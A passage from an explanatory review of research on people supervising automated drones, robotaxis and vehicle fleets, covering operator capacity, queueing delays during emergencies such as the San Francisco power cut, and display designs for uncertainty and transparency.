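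More automation benefited people who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, but not those who rated themselves poor at it. So automation did not help those who might need it most, people who find it hard to do several things at once. People may need to be good at directing their attention to make use of the attention that automation frees.

The experiment by Wright and colleagues suggests that no single level of automation is best for every operator in changing conditions, but the participants were split into groups of about fifteen, so the exact pattern may not hold up in a larger sample. The convoy's plans often failed, but the main measures were targets spotted, false alarms, situation awareness and workload, none of which shows how quickly participants found a new route. RoboLeader itself never failed, so the experiment can't show who would recover best if RoboLeader started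 sending the convoy into roadblocks.

### Why the results may differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. The meta-analysis covers cases in which the automation stopped working. In the nuclear experiment, the automation kept working and something else failed. Automation could easily make the first kind of failure harder to handle and the second easier, in which case both findings would be correct.

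The effect probably also depends on which stage the computer takes over. The procedure system in the control room worked through known steps, but the crew still had to work out what to do about the valve. That may have protected them from the loss of understanding that Onnasch's team expected when a computer selects the actions.

It also matters whether anything reports the fault. When the relief valve stuck, the procedure system could not go on to the next step, which at least hinted that something was wrong. Automation that carries on with bad information gives no such hint. The 2025 experiment with airline pilots fits this. Autopilot did not delay them in noticing the engine failure, which a gauge showed, but with autopilot more of them were too late in noticing the ice, which no gauge showed.

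Those pilots were professionals, so expertise doesn't remove the danger, though it may reduce it. Licensed nuclear operators know their plant well enough to diagnose a stuck valve without a computer, while a student who has spent an hour with a new simulation has little knowledge to draw on. Onnasch's team found no sign that experts were less affected, but only three of their 18 experiments included experts. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles by studying complex work directly. Such a difference would explain their results, but so would the fact that the automation never failed in their experiment.

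The frequency of failures affects both how well people cope and how much the trade-off matters. Suppose that automation saves a time B on each mission when it works and costs an extra time C when it fails, and that it fails on a fraction p of missions. The average gain per mission is

G = (1 − p) × B − p × C

If automation saves two minutes on each mission where it works and adds 18 minutes on each mission where it fails, it saves time overall as long as it fails on fewer than 10% of missions. At a failure rate of 1%, a failure would have to add more than three hours to cancel the benefit. Automation can therefore be worth having even if the lumberjack effect is real.

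But C may grow as p shrinks. People tend to miss the first failure of a reliable system and catch later ones more easily, because by then they are looking for them. Most experiments pack several failures into an hour or two, while a real operator may go months without one. The experiments may therefore underestimate C for rare failures, even among trained crews. And if the failure destroys the drone or injures someone, saving two minutes on each of the other flights can't make up for the loss.

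## How does supervising several vehicles affect the response to an emergency?

One person can supervise several vehicles at once but can't steer them all by hand. Employers like supervisory control because it saves on staff and training. However, a vehicle in trouble may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, and this delay can't be observed in experiments with a single vehicle.

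Under manual control, twenty vehicles need twenty operators, so each vehicle has someone's attention when trouble starts. A single supervisor handling twenty vehicles one at a time could solve each problem as fast as any of those operators and still reach the last vehicle far too late.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can handle. The usual estimate depends on two times. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring performance back to that level.

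Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. After dealing with it, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough to give four other drones 15 seconds each. So the operator can handle five:

FO = NT / IT + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

where FO is the fan-out, NT is the neglect time and IT is the interaction time.

Each drone takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20% of the operator's time, so five drones leave the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit is three drones, because a fourth would keep the operator busy 80% of the time.

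Estimates of fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control, vary widely. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that a universal limit is impractical because the number depends so much on the task, the interface and the vehicles' behaviour.

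### Adding the time that vehicles wait

The simple formula works only if the vehicles need attention one after another and the operator always notices at once. Neither is likely in an emergency. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time, WT, which is how long a vehicle in trouble waits before the operator attends to it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from five to three, and at 45 seconds it falls to two.

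To see how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Nine were military officers or in officer training. The drones flew their routes by themselves, but unexpected events required participants to change the plan seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other.

Four groups of three people each used a different schedule display. The simplest was a table of times. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. All four groups used supervisory control, including the one that Cummings and Mitchell labelled "manual".

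Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity for the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. These percentages compare calculations with and without the waits, so they do not measure how much worse anybody performed. In the example with five drones, an average wait of 12 seconds would reduce predicted capacity by 36%, and an average wait of 77 seconds would reduce it by 67%.

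Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds, presumably in total over a session, because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. They waited 82 seconds while the operator worked out and entered a solution, and 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone.

The figure of 264 seconds may be too high. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so they could have included time the operator spent thinking about the problem. But the typical cases they describe sound like lapses, such as forgetting to fire on a target and leaving the drone circling.

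The worst-performing display was designed to prevent overload. It highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help. According to the calculation, they could not effectively handle even the four drones they had. Only three people used each display, so one or two poor operators could have produced this result, but a planning aid could plausibly distract operators in this way.

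The formula is also limited because waiting time rises with the number of vehicles, as queues get longer and the vehicles become harder to keep track of. Waiting times measured with four drones can therefore show that four is too many, but not how an operator would cope with eight.

### Noticing a fault without finding its cause

A better display can greatly shorten some of these delays. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the health of five simulated drones. At first the operators could see only one drone at a time and had to compare each reading with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine monitoring a sixth.

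The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal readings. Operators now spotted most faults within about five seconds and did as well with ten drones as with five. The same people did the task each time, so practice may have helped.

However, the new display did not help operators find the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average with the paper checklist. An operator who knows that one of ten drones has a fault, but not the cause, can do little about it and still has to watch the other nine.

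Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could control the missions and cameras of only three. In an emergency, the operator may have to switch from supervising to controlling several drones at once. An operator who can normally supervise 15 drones could therefore be overloaded when four of them need new missions.

### When every vehicle needs help at once

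Even a fan-out formula that includes waiting time uses averages, which are a reasonable guide when vehicles need help at different times. For example, if each of 20 vehicles needs help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, a single operator has only ten minutes of work an hour.

Now suppose that a storm makes all 20 vehicles request help at the same moment. It is still ten minutes of work, but the operator can deal with only one request at a time, and the last vehicle has to wait for the other 19:

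19 × 30 = 570 seconds

With four operators, each takes five vehicles, and the last vehicle in each group waits for four others:

4 × 30 = 120 seconds

The employer would need seven operators to bring the longest wait down to 60 seconds. Each would have less than a minute and a half of work in an ordinary hour, and Hart's four-hour experiment showed that people pay little attention to a screen when they have almost nothing to do.

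The delay in this example comes entirely from the number of requests and the number of operators. The operators still have their situation awareness and flying skills, know about every request, and handle each one as quickly as they normally would.

A long queue can also build up when requests don't all arrive at once. Ten operators who take 30 seconds per request can answer 1,200 requests an hour. At 1,100 an hour, they keep up. At 1,500 an hour, they have 300 unanswered requests after the first hour, and the next vehicle to join the queue will wait 15 minutes. Operators who have kept up for months may therefore be close to the rate at which they fall behind.

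### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025).

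Waymo explained the problem three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they go ahead. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion.

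Waymo introduced these checks when its service was new and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. They resemble management by consent, a precaution that takes little of the operators' time when a car occasionally meets a broken traffic light. In a citywide power cut, however, cars can send requests about thousands of broken lights on the same afternoon.

The cars' automation had not broken down. By Waymo's account, they could recognise a dark traffic light and were designed to follow the rule for crossing it. So this was not the kind of failure that the lumberjack effect concerns.

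Waymo did not say how many requests it received, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger staff would have been enough. The account is also Waymo's own, and a company would rather blame excessive caution than a lack of preparation.

The episode shows that robotaxis could be held up at a dark junction waiting for someone elsewhere to answer, whereas a human driver can look both ways and go. It doesn't establish that the robotaxis did worse than human drivers, who were stuck in the same gridlock.

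During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the update was reaching the whole fleet.

In terms of fan-out, the update should lengthen the cars' neglect time, whereas hiring more staff would only shorten the queue. But the update also removes some human checks just when conditions are unusual. Whether that is safe depends on how often the staff's answers had changed what a car was about to do. If staff almost always approved the car's plan, the checks mostly caused delay, but if they often caught mistakes, the cars still need some other protection. Waymo published no figures on this.

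### One pilot and 76 delivery drones

Some events affect a whole fleet but need only one response. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested such events in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a joint project of Oregon State University and the drone delivery company Wing. Six Wing pilots at a company training facility supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in two one-hour trials.

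The drones received orders and made deliveries without the pilot's help. The pilot watched for other aircraft and bad weather, and decided whether to pause the system, which would stop any more drones from taking off. The command to pause is the same whether 27 or 76 drones are in the air.

Each pilot began with a smaller fleet, based at either 10 or 24 sites, and then supervised a larger one.

| Result | Smaller fleet, 10 sites | Smaller fleet, 24 sites | Larger fleet, 24 sites |
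|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Average workload (0 to 100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. The estimates stayed well below 60, the point where overload begins on their scale, even when two crewed aircraft approached the delivery area. A computer model that the team built for the study had predicted average workloads of about 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one.

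The last event was bad weather. About 52 minutes into each trial, an experimenter replaced the airport weather report on the pilot's screen. With the smaller fleets, the important change was the wind speed, which rose from 12 to 22 knots in a line of coded text. The pilots were supposed to pause the system.

Just over two minutes later, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. With the smaller fleets, four of the six had not paused the system and gave the wrong answer. Three of them also got a similar question wrong three and a half minutes later. With the larger fleet, only one pilot seems to have made this mistake.

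The overall scores were high despite this result because most of the questions came when nothing needed changing and "no" was the right answer. The weather was the only event that required the pilots to act, and most of them were late the first time they met it. They were late because they had been watching for other aircraft, not because they were overloaded. They spent only about 5% of their display-viewing time on the weather report.

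The study by Adams and colleagues gives good reason to think that the number of drones matters little when the drones handle their own problems and the pilot gives one command to all of them. Adams and colleagues did not test what happens when 20 of the 76 drones need separate decisions. Their claim that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse is too strong, because the study had only six pilots, and all of them supervised the larger fleet second, after they had learned what to expect.

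### Handing the emergency to someone else

Large fleets will produce such decisions regularly. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) cites industry experts who said that a delivery drone would probably meet an unexpected event about once a week and would handle most of these events by itself. At that rate, a fleet of 100 drones would have about 14 events a day, and a fleet of 5,000 would have more than 700.

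ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, built a computer model of a person supervising up to 100 delivery drones. The model covered three kinds of unexpected event: the loss of a drone's control link, a mid-air collision, and an airspace emergency that forces drones to land. In some runs the supervisor dealt with the event, and in others the supervisor passed it to a colleague who handled all unexpected events in a larger region.

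A lost link or a collision added little to the supervisor's workload if a colleague took over, but more if the supervisor had to deal with it while watching the other drones. An emergency in the airspace reduced the supervisor's workload because fewer drones were left to watch. Those drones had stopped making deliveries, so the lower workload did not mean that the operation had recovered well.

No people took part in these 11,700 simulated runs. The researchers had planned an experiment with human participants but dropped it in 2021 to do more modelling. They used the same modelling software that later overestimated the workload of Wing's pilots, so there is little reason to trust the exact workload figures.

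The model also left out the hardest cases, in which unexpected events happen at the same time or one event leads to another. The researchers did not model the colleague who takes over, either. If every supervisor in a region passes emergencies to the same person, a storm could give that person a queue as long as the one in the earlier calculation.

### Taking on extra vehicles

The calculation with four operators assumed that they could divide the vehicles perfectly and instantly. In practice they have to agree who takes which vehicles, and each has to learn what the new ones are doing. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles. But the single operator had an advantage when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a team had to spend time coordinating.

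A sudden increase in the number of vehicles may be a problem in itself. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones flying together. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the participants had to say what colour it had been.

Accuracy hardly changed when a clip had two more drones than the previous one. When it had eight more, participants did worse than those for whom the number had not changed. Several said the large jumps were stressful or made them feel panicked. Oddly, after small decreases, participants tended to report a higher workload than when the number stayed the same, as though they had not yet recovered from the larger group.

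These results are only suggestive because they are patterns in averages from a simple online task, and a real control system would usually report a missing drone automatically. But if the effect is confirmed, an operator who takes over eight drones from an overloaded colleague may do worse at first than someone who has been watching the same total from the start.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

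*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes military field trials at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. The trials were part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One person at a time commanded a mixed group of small drones and ground robots that searched a mock town for a target.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a model of the town and assigned tasks such as surveying the outside of a building. Software chose which robots to send, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it without an order. The commander therefore dealt mostly with groups and tasks, which kept the number of decisions well below the number of robots.

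The researchers estimated the commanders' workload throughout, and 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were above the overload threshold, which would average just under two minutes per hour. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but "just for a few minutes at a time". The commanders still completed their missions.

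The trials are strong evidence that one trained person can direct a force of this size outdoors, with real wind and batteries and an unreliable radio network. They are weaker evidence about emergencies. Only two commanders took part, both from the team that had developed the system, and no larger crew commanded the same robots for comparison. It is also unclear from the 3.2% average whether the overload came at harmless moments or whenever something went wrong.

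A swarm's mission could also succeed even if several robots dropped out, and the robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. A taxi company can't accept the loss of a vehicle carrying a passenger, so it needs to know the longest time any vehicle waits for help as well as how the fleet performs overall.

The Wing study, the ASSURE model and the 100-robot trials are also less independent than they look, because Julie Adams of Oregon State University was the lead author of all three.

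### Rules on how many vehicles one person may operate

In 2022, according to ASSURE, section 107.35 of the US federal aviation regulations prohibited one person from operating several drones at the same time in commercial and public safety work. ASSURE's researchers wanted the FAA to relax the ban eventually, but thought the agency needed better evidence first. In about 100 earlier studies, they found no field tests that resembled the operations companies were planning, and very few studies that measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft.

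Even with the ban in place, Wing's pilots were routinely supervising several delivery drones at a time by 2024.

A fixed ratio of vehicles to people is simple to enforce, but it would be too strict for some fleets and too loose for others. One pilot may be enough for 76 drones if a single command stops them all from taking off, while twenty cars that each need a separate answer can overwhelm one person within minutes.

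After the San Francisco power cut, Cummings and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, said that robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure that they can cope with large-scale failures. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time. A regulator could, for example, ask a company to simulate a citywide power cut and report the longest time any car waited for an answer.

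## What should the display show when the situation is uncertain?

When a drone stops halfway down a corridor, its supervisor depends on the display for nearly everything they need to know: what has changed, what the automation is doing and why, how uncertain its assessment is, and what can still be done.

Most experiments on such displays compare supervisors with other supervisors, so they can show that a display helps but not whether it makes a supervisor as quick as someone steering by hand.

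### What changed?

In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) tested an aid for people who return to a mission after an interruption. Twelve people, mostly students, each commanded a team of simulated drones that protected a convoy. Three large wall screens showed the map and the state of the mission. Three times in each mission, the commander had to leave for a minute to work on a puzzle in the next room.

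Some commanders had a timeline on a tablet. It marked attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes scheduled too late to protect the convoy, and changes in the radio links. For most of these events, tapping the mark showed details on the wall map for five seconds.

Scott and colleagues measured recovery time from the commander's return to the first action that addressed the situation, which comes before everything is safe again. They scored the decision separately, giving two points for the best response, one for a poorer response and none for doing nothing.

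Commanders with the timeline tended to respond more slowly but choose better responses, especially when several were possible. Neither difference was statistically significant. Officer trainees took 25 seconds longer with the timeline, while the other participants took about one second longer. The 25-second difference is hard to reconcile with the 6.6-second standard deviation the article gives for the trainees' times.

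Only two participants tapped the timeline, so any better decisions are hard to attribute to it. Others may have lost time looking at it. Most participants compared the map with their memory of it, and they found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the wall.

In a later study, *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings again put an interactive timeline on a side display, with better results. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, people with this aid recovered both faster and more accurately, so showing a history of events does not have to slow recovery.

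In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) found with 22 students that simple arrows can also help. The students supervised a simulated ship whose computer held it in position against wind and waves. They watched nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power, and the aid placed an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen by a significant amount. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to taking over fully or detaching the ship. In half of the scenarios, they had spent the previous two minutes on an unrelated task.

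| Mean result | Interrupted, no arrows | Interrupted, arrows | Not interrupted, no arrows | Not interrupted, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 58% | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| Time to respond correctly | 26.4 s | 23.9 s | 14.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Workload (0 to 150) | 78.6 | 67.3 | 49.6 | 52.7 |

After an interruption, the arrows made students as accurate as if they had been watching all along, and lowered their workload. The arrows may also have saved them 2.5 seconds, but this result is less certain because it was significant only in a one-sided test. Interrupted students with arrows still took about nine seconds longer than uninterrupted students without arrows. Van der Kleij and colleagues think this is because the arrows showed what had changed but did not remind the students what they had been doing.

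The arrows did not help students who had been watching throughout. Their accuracy was lower with arrows, though this could easily be chance, and some complained that the arrows distracted them. Van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that the arrows raised these students' workload, but the difference was only three points and they report no separate test of it. They suggest showing the arrows only when an operator needs them, which is reasonable, but the computer would then have to detect when the operator had lost track.

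### Fast answers and correct answers

Experimenters need to measure speed and correctness separately because a display can improve one at the expense of the other. Which matters more depends on the cost of a mistake. If an operator takes a time t to decide, chooses correctly with probability a, and loses a further time C after a wrong choice, the average time lost is

L = t + (1 − a) × C

Suppose that an operator without an aid decides in 10 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while an operator with the aid takes 15 seconds and is right 80% of the time. If a wrong turn adds another minute, the average delay is 34 seconds without the aid and 27 seconds with it. If a wrong turn adds only 15 seconds, the averages are 16 and 18 seconds, so the aid increases the average delay. If the drone will hit a wall in 12 seconds, the operator with the aid decides too late to prevent the crash.

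The ship experiment averaged times for correct answers only, which can also mislead. An aid that helps people solve difficult cases may appear to slow them down, because the average now includes those cases. Without the aid, people would have got them wrong and the experimenters would have left out those times.

### Feeling a hazard approach

Arrows and timelines work only if the operator looks at them. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a vest with 40 small vibration motors. Eighteen people at Cranfield University in England monitored either a simulated self-driving vehicle or drone while up to three other vehicles approached it. They used camera views, the vest, or both. The position of each vibration showed where a threat was coming from, including whether it was above or below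 the drone.

Participants rated their own situation awareness after each trial. For the drone, ratings averaged 16.0 with the screens alone, 21.5 with the vest alone and 21.5 with both. For the ground vehicle, they averaged 21.3 with the screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. Workload did not differ significantly between the three arrangements.

Participants also reported how many vehicles were approaching and from where, but Wang and colleagues do not say how often these answers were right or how long they took. This is a serious gap because participants who missed a vehicle would not have known to rate their awareness lower.

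The simulator also had the exact position of every vehicle, whereas a real vest would depend on sensors that might fail. The results are a good reason to test vibration as an alarm, but they don't establish the article's conclusion that it is "sufficient for hazard awareness".

### What is the automation doing, and why?

Transparency is how far a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and how sure it is. Many experiments use a model with three levels that Chen and other US Army researchers proposed in 2014. For a drone that has turned back from a blocked corridor, the display could show:

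1. Current action: the drone is heading for the side room.
2. Reasons: the corridor is blocked, and the side room offers the shortest remaining route.
3. Projected outcome, with uncertainty: the drone should be outside in 40 seconds, but its sensors have not confirmed that the far door is open.

With only the first level, the operator can follow what the drone is doing but can't easily judge whether doing it is a good idea. The second and third levels give the operator something to check. For example, an operator who knows that the far door is locked can stop the drone before it gets there.

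*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the broadest summary of the evidence, covering 17 experiments. More transparency tended to help people accept good proposals and reject bad ones. Some experiments found no effect on the accuracy of these decisions, but none found a decline. Workload rose in only two of the experiments.

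In one task, a computer proposed plans for defending a base with air, land and sea vehicles, and participants had to choose the best one. They chose correctly more often when they could see more of the reasons and projections behind the plans, and their workload did not change. In one experiment with several vehicles, people took longer to respond to the plans with the extra information, but another experiment found no clear difference.

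These were mostly routine choices, even though some of the proposals were wrong. Rejecting a bad plan before the vehicles move is useful, but it doesn't test whether someone can recover once a vehicle is in trouble. In six of the 17 experiments, people monitored the automation but never had to intervene.

More information about the automation has sometimes helped operators in less routine situations. In one experiment, operators started evasive manoeuvres sooner when they had more information about their drones. Skraaning and Jamieson found that licensed nuclear operators also responded faster to plant upsets when their displays showed what the automatic components were doing. But when the researchers added separate displays for automation that ran the whole plant, operators got no clear benefit and detected fewer deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble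 monitoring the automation and the plant at once, and that the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant.

The display should probably put an explanation close to whatever it explains. If a drone turns back because of rubble, for instance, the display could mark the rubble on the map the supervisor is already using. A written explanation on another screen would give the supervisor one more thing to monitor.

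### When the display recognises the fault

Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* tested how well people handled warnings and alarms. Forty-eight people with no experience of supervising drones each used one of three displays to supervise a single simulated drone. The standard display was based on commercial software. The less transparent version left out normal ranges, the causes of alarms and suggested solutions. The more transparent one highlighted abnormal readings and the suggested solution, and colour-coded alarms by priority.

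| Mean result | Less transparent | Standard | More transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings detected | 81.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Time to detect a warning | 9.7 s | 9.8 s | 4.1 s |
| Time to prioritise alarms | 17.5 s | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Time to fix an alarm | 6.6 s | 6.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Correct answers about the drone and mission | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 49 | 44 | 37 |

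The more transparent display was significantly better than the standard one on every measure in the table except the share of warnings detected. People did not have to trade accuracy for speed, and they found the work easier.

However, much of this improvement probably came from automation. The more transparent display compared each reading with its normal range for the operator, while people with the least transparent display had to look up normal ranges and solutions in a document. Kaber therefore changed both how much of the task the computer did and how much of its work the operator could see.

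The alarms also had known solutions. Highlighting the right button works very well for a fault the designers expected, but it can't help much when the computer has misidentified the fault or has no suitable procedure.

### How sure is it?

A drone's icon on a map looks equally precise whether its position is accurate to ten centimetres or ten metres. One way to show the difference is to draw a circle around every place where the drone might be. If its position was known to within r₀ when it lost its signal, and it can drift at a speed of up to s, the radius of the circle after a time t is

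r = r₀ + s × t

Suppose the drone's last known position was accurate to one metre and the drone can drift by half a metre per second. After ten seconds, the circle of possible positions has a radius of six metres. If the nearest wall was two metres from the icon, the drone could have reached it after two seconds. An operator who sees the circle touch the wall knows that the drone may not be safe even though it is hovering.

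It is harder to say how much such displays help in practice. The experiments in the 2022 review generally made displays more transparent by adding information in steps. In one experiment with several vehicles, the most transparent display introduced projections and uncertainty at the same step, so any benefit from that step could have come from either. Confidence figures also have to be accurate. A computer should be right about eight times out of ten when it reports 80% confidence, but if the emergency is rare, designers have few cases to check the figure against.

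When two sources disagree, the display can show the operator both. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested this with 33 people, who watched video simulations of a ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. At a narrow passage, the vehicle stopped and the participant had to either let it continue or take over. The vehicle's camera showed a clear path. The drone's view of the same place either agreed or showed a truck or fallen logs in the way.

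People chose to take over 31.8% of the time when the views conflicted (42 takeovers) and 7.6% of the time when the views agreed (10 takeovers). Each person made four decisions in each condition. Decision times did not differ significantly. The average rating of the system's reliability fell from 6.4 to 2.9 out of 7 when the views conflicted.

The path was clear in every case that Andersson and Othman analysed, so these takeovers were all unnecessary. They were still reasonable, because the vehicle had already stopped and an unnecessary takeover would have been much less serious than hitting a truck. But because the drone's view was never the only correct one, the experiment can't show whether people would have caught an obstacle that the vehicle's camera had missed. Catching such obstacles is the main reason to send a drone ahead. The experiment also didn't require anyone to drive after choosing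 to take over.

Several participants were confused about when the drone had taken its picture, and one asked for the display to show the time difference. Andersson and Othman recommend this but didn't test it. It would be easy to add and could resolve some conflicts between the two views immediately. If the drone photographed a truck ten seconds ago and the vehicle's camera now shows an empty road, the truck has probably moved. If both pictures are current, one of the sensors may be faulty. Despite the conflicts, only three participants said they would have preferred a system without the drone's view.

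### What can still be done?

When an event is completely unexpected, the computer may have no good plan to recommend, but it may still have data on the remaining battery, the radio range and the location of walls. In ecological interface design, a method developed by Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, the designer works out what limits the possible actions and shows those limits on the display, so that the operator can see what is still possible and work out a solution.

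Van Lochem, Borst and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas*, built a display of this kind at Delft. The operator had to keep drones over distant areas without losing radio contact. Each radio had a range of one kilometre, so the operator could reach further only by placing some drones as relays. Circles on the map showed how far the ground station and each relay could communicate, and smaller circles showed the ground the drones' cameras covered. A strip at the side showed the drones' altitudes for comparison, and the display showed drones in red when they came too close to each other.

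Ten people each carried out six missions, making 60 runs. In 20 runs they lost no points. In another 33 they gained more points from watching the target areas than they lost through broken contact and drones flying too close together. The remaining seven runs failed. Participants usually found the strategy the researchers expected, and they rated the range circles as very useful.

Their main difficulty was with batteries. Icons showed how full each battery was but not how long it would last. When a relay ran out of power, every drone that depended on it lost contact. To prevent this, the operator had to launch a replacement early enough:

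latest launch = battery time left − flying time to the relay's position

If a relay drone can stay up for another 12 minutes and its replacement needs three minutes to get there, the replacement has to leave within nine minutes. The operator has to keep estimating both times for several drones. A countdown beside each relay would show how much time is left to send its replacement. Van Lochem and colleagues recommend adding information about how long the batteries will last.

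The range circles also encouraged a bad habit. Participants tended to place relays at the very edge of a circle, as though the signal were perfect inside it and absent outside. In the simulation, signal strength S actually fell with the fourth power of the distance d:

S ∝ 1 / d⁴

Moving a relay from 1,000 metres to 900 would therefore have made the signal about 50% stronger. Van Lochem and colleagues suggest shading the area inside the circle to show this difference. Any display that marks the limit of what is possible could have the same problem, because operators may treat everything inside the line as equally safe.

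The experiment tested only an ecological display, so it can't show whether people did better with it than they would have with an ordinary map. Only one of the six missions included a sudden battery failure. In the mission with six drones, icons and labels began to cover parts of the map.

### Fifteen drones on a table

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset that uses three dimensions to fit more drones on the display. It adds a miniature city to the operator's view of the room, with small models of the drones moving around the buildings. It also shows a flat map, a status list and a camera picture. The operator can let the drones work alone, draw a new route for one of them or fly it by hand.

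Six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The experimenters paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions about what was happening. Two of the three pauses came during GPS errors, so the experiment tested the pilots' awareness when something had gone wrong.

| Mean result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
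| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. Their figures give some reason to doubt this, because nearly all of the decline in awareness of drone status came between five and ten drones. The larger fleets also had more GPS errors, so the pilots had to track more problems as well as more drones.

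The drop in output per drone with 15 drones is less worrying. At 32.1 points each, the fleet covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points, so some drones may have been running out of points to inspect.

The study had only six pilots and tested no other display, so it can't show whether the miniature city was better than a flat screen. It also does not report how long the pilots took to deal with a GPS error. During these errors, the model drones appeared in slightly wrong places, so the pilots used them only as a rough guide and relied on the camera for precise steering.

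The pilots' comments on earlier versions may be more useful to designers than the scores. At first, the miniature city automatically zoomed in on any drone the pilot selected, turned to match it and followed it. Pilots could take control of that drone faster, but they lost track of the rest of the mission. Xu and colleagues replaced the automatic zoom with a gentler one. The Duke tablet has a worse form of the same problem, because opening its camera view removes the map. Most of the FleetScape pilots put the camera picture just above the miniature city, so they could steer a drone through the camera and glance down to see where it should go next.

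## How can control be divided so that the operator has time to think?

A display can show the operator what has gone wrong and what the vehicle can still do, but the operator needs time to use that information. The simplest way to provide that time is to build a vehicle that gets itself into a safe state and waits. If the vehicle can't wait for long, designers can move some of the operator's work to the computer or make the necessary commands quicker to give.

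### Vehicles that wait

| Behaviour | What it requires | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Working rotors, a good position fix and enough battery | The battery is low, or the drone has lost its position near a wall |
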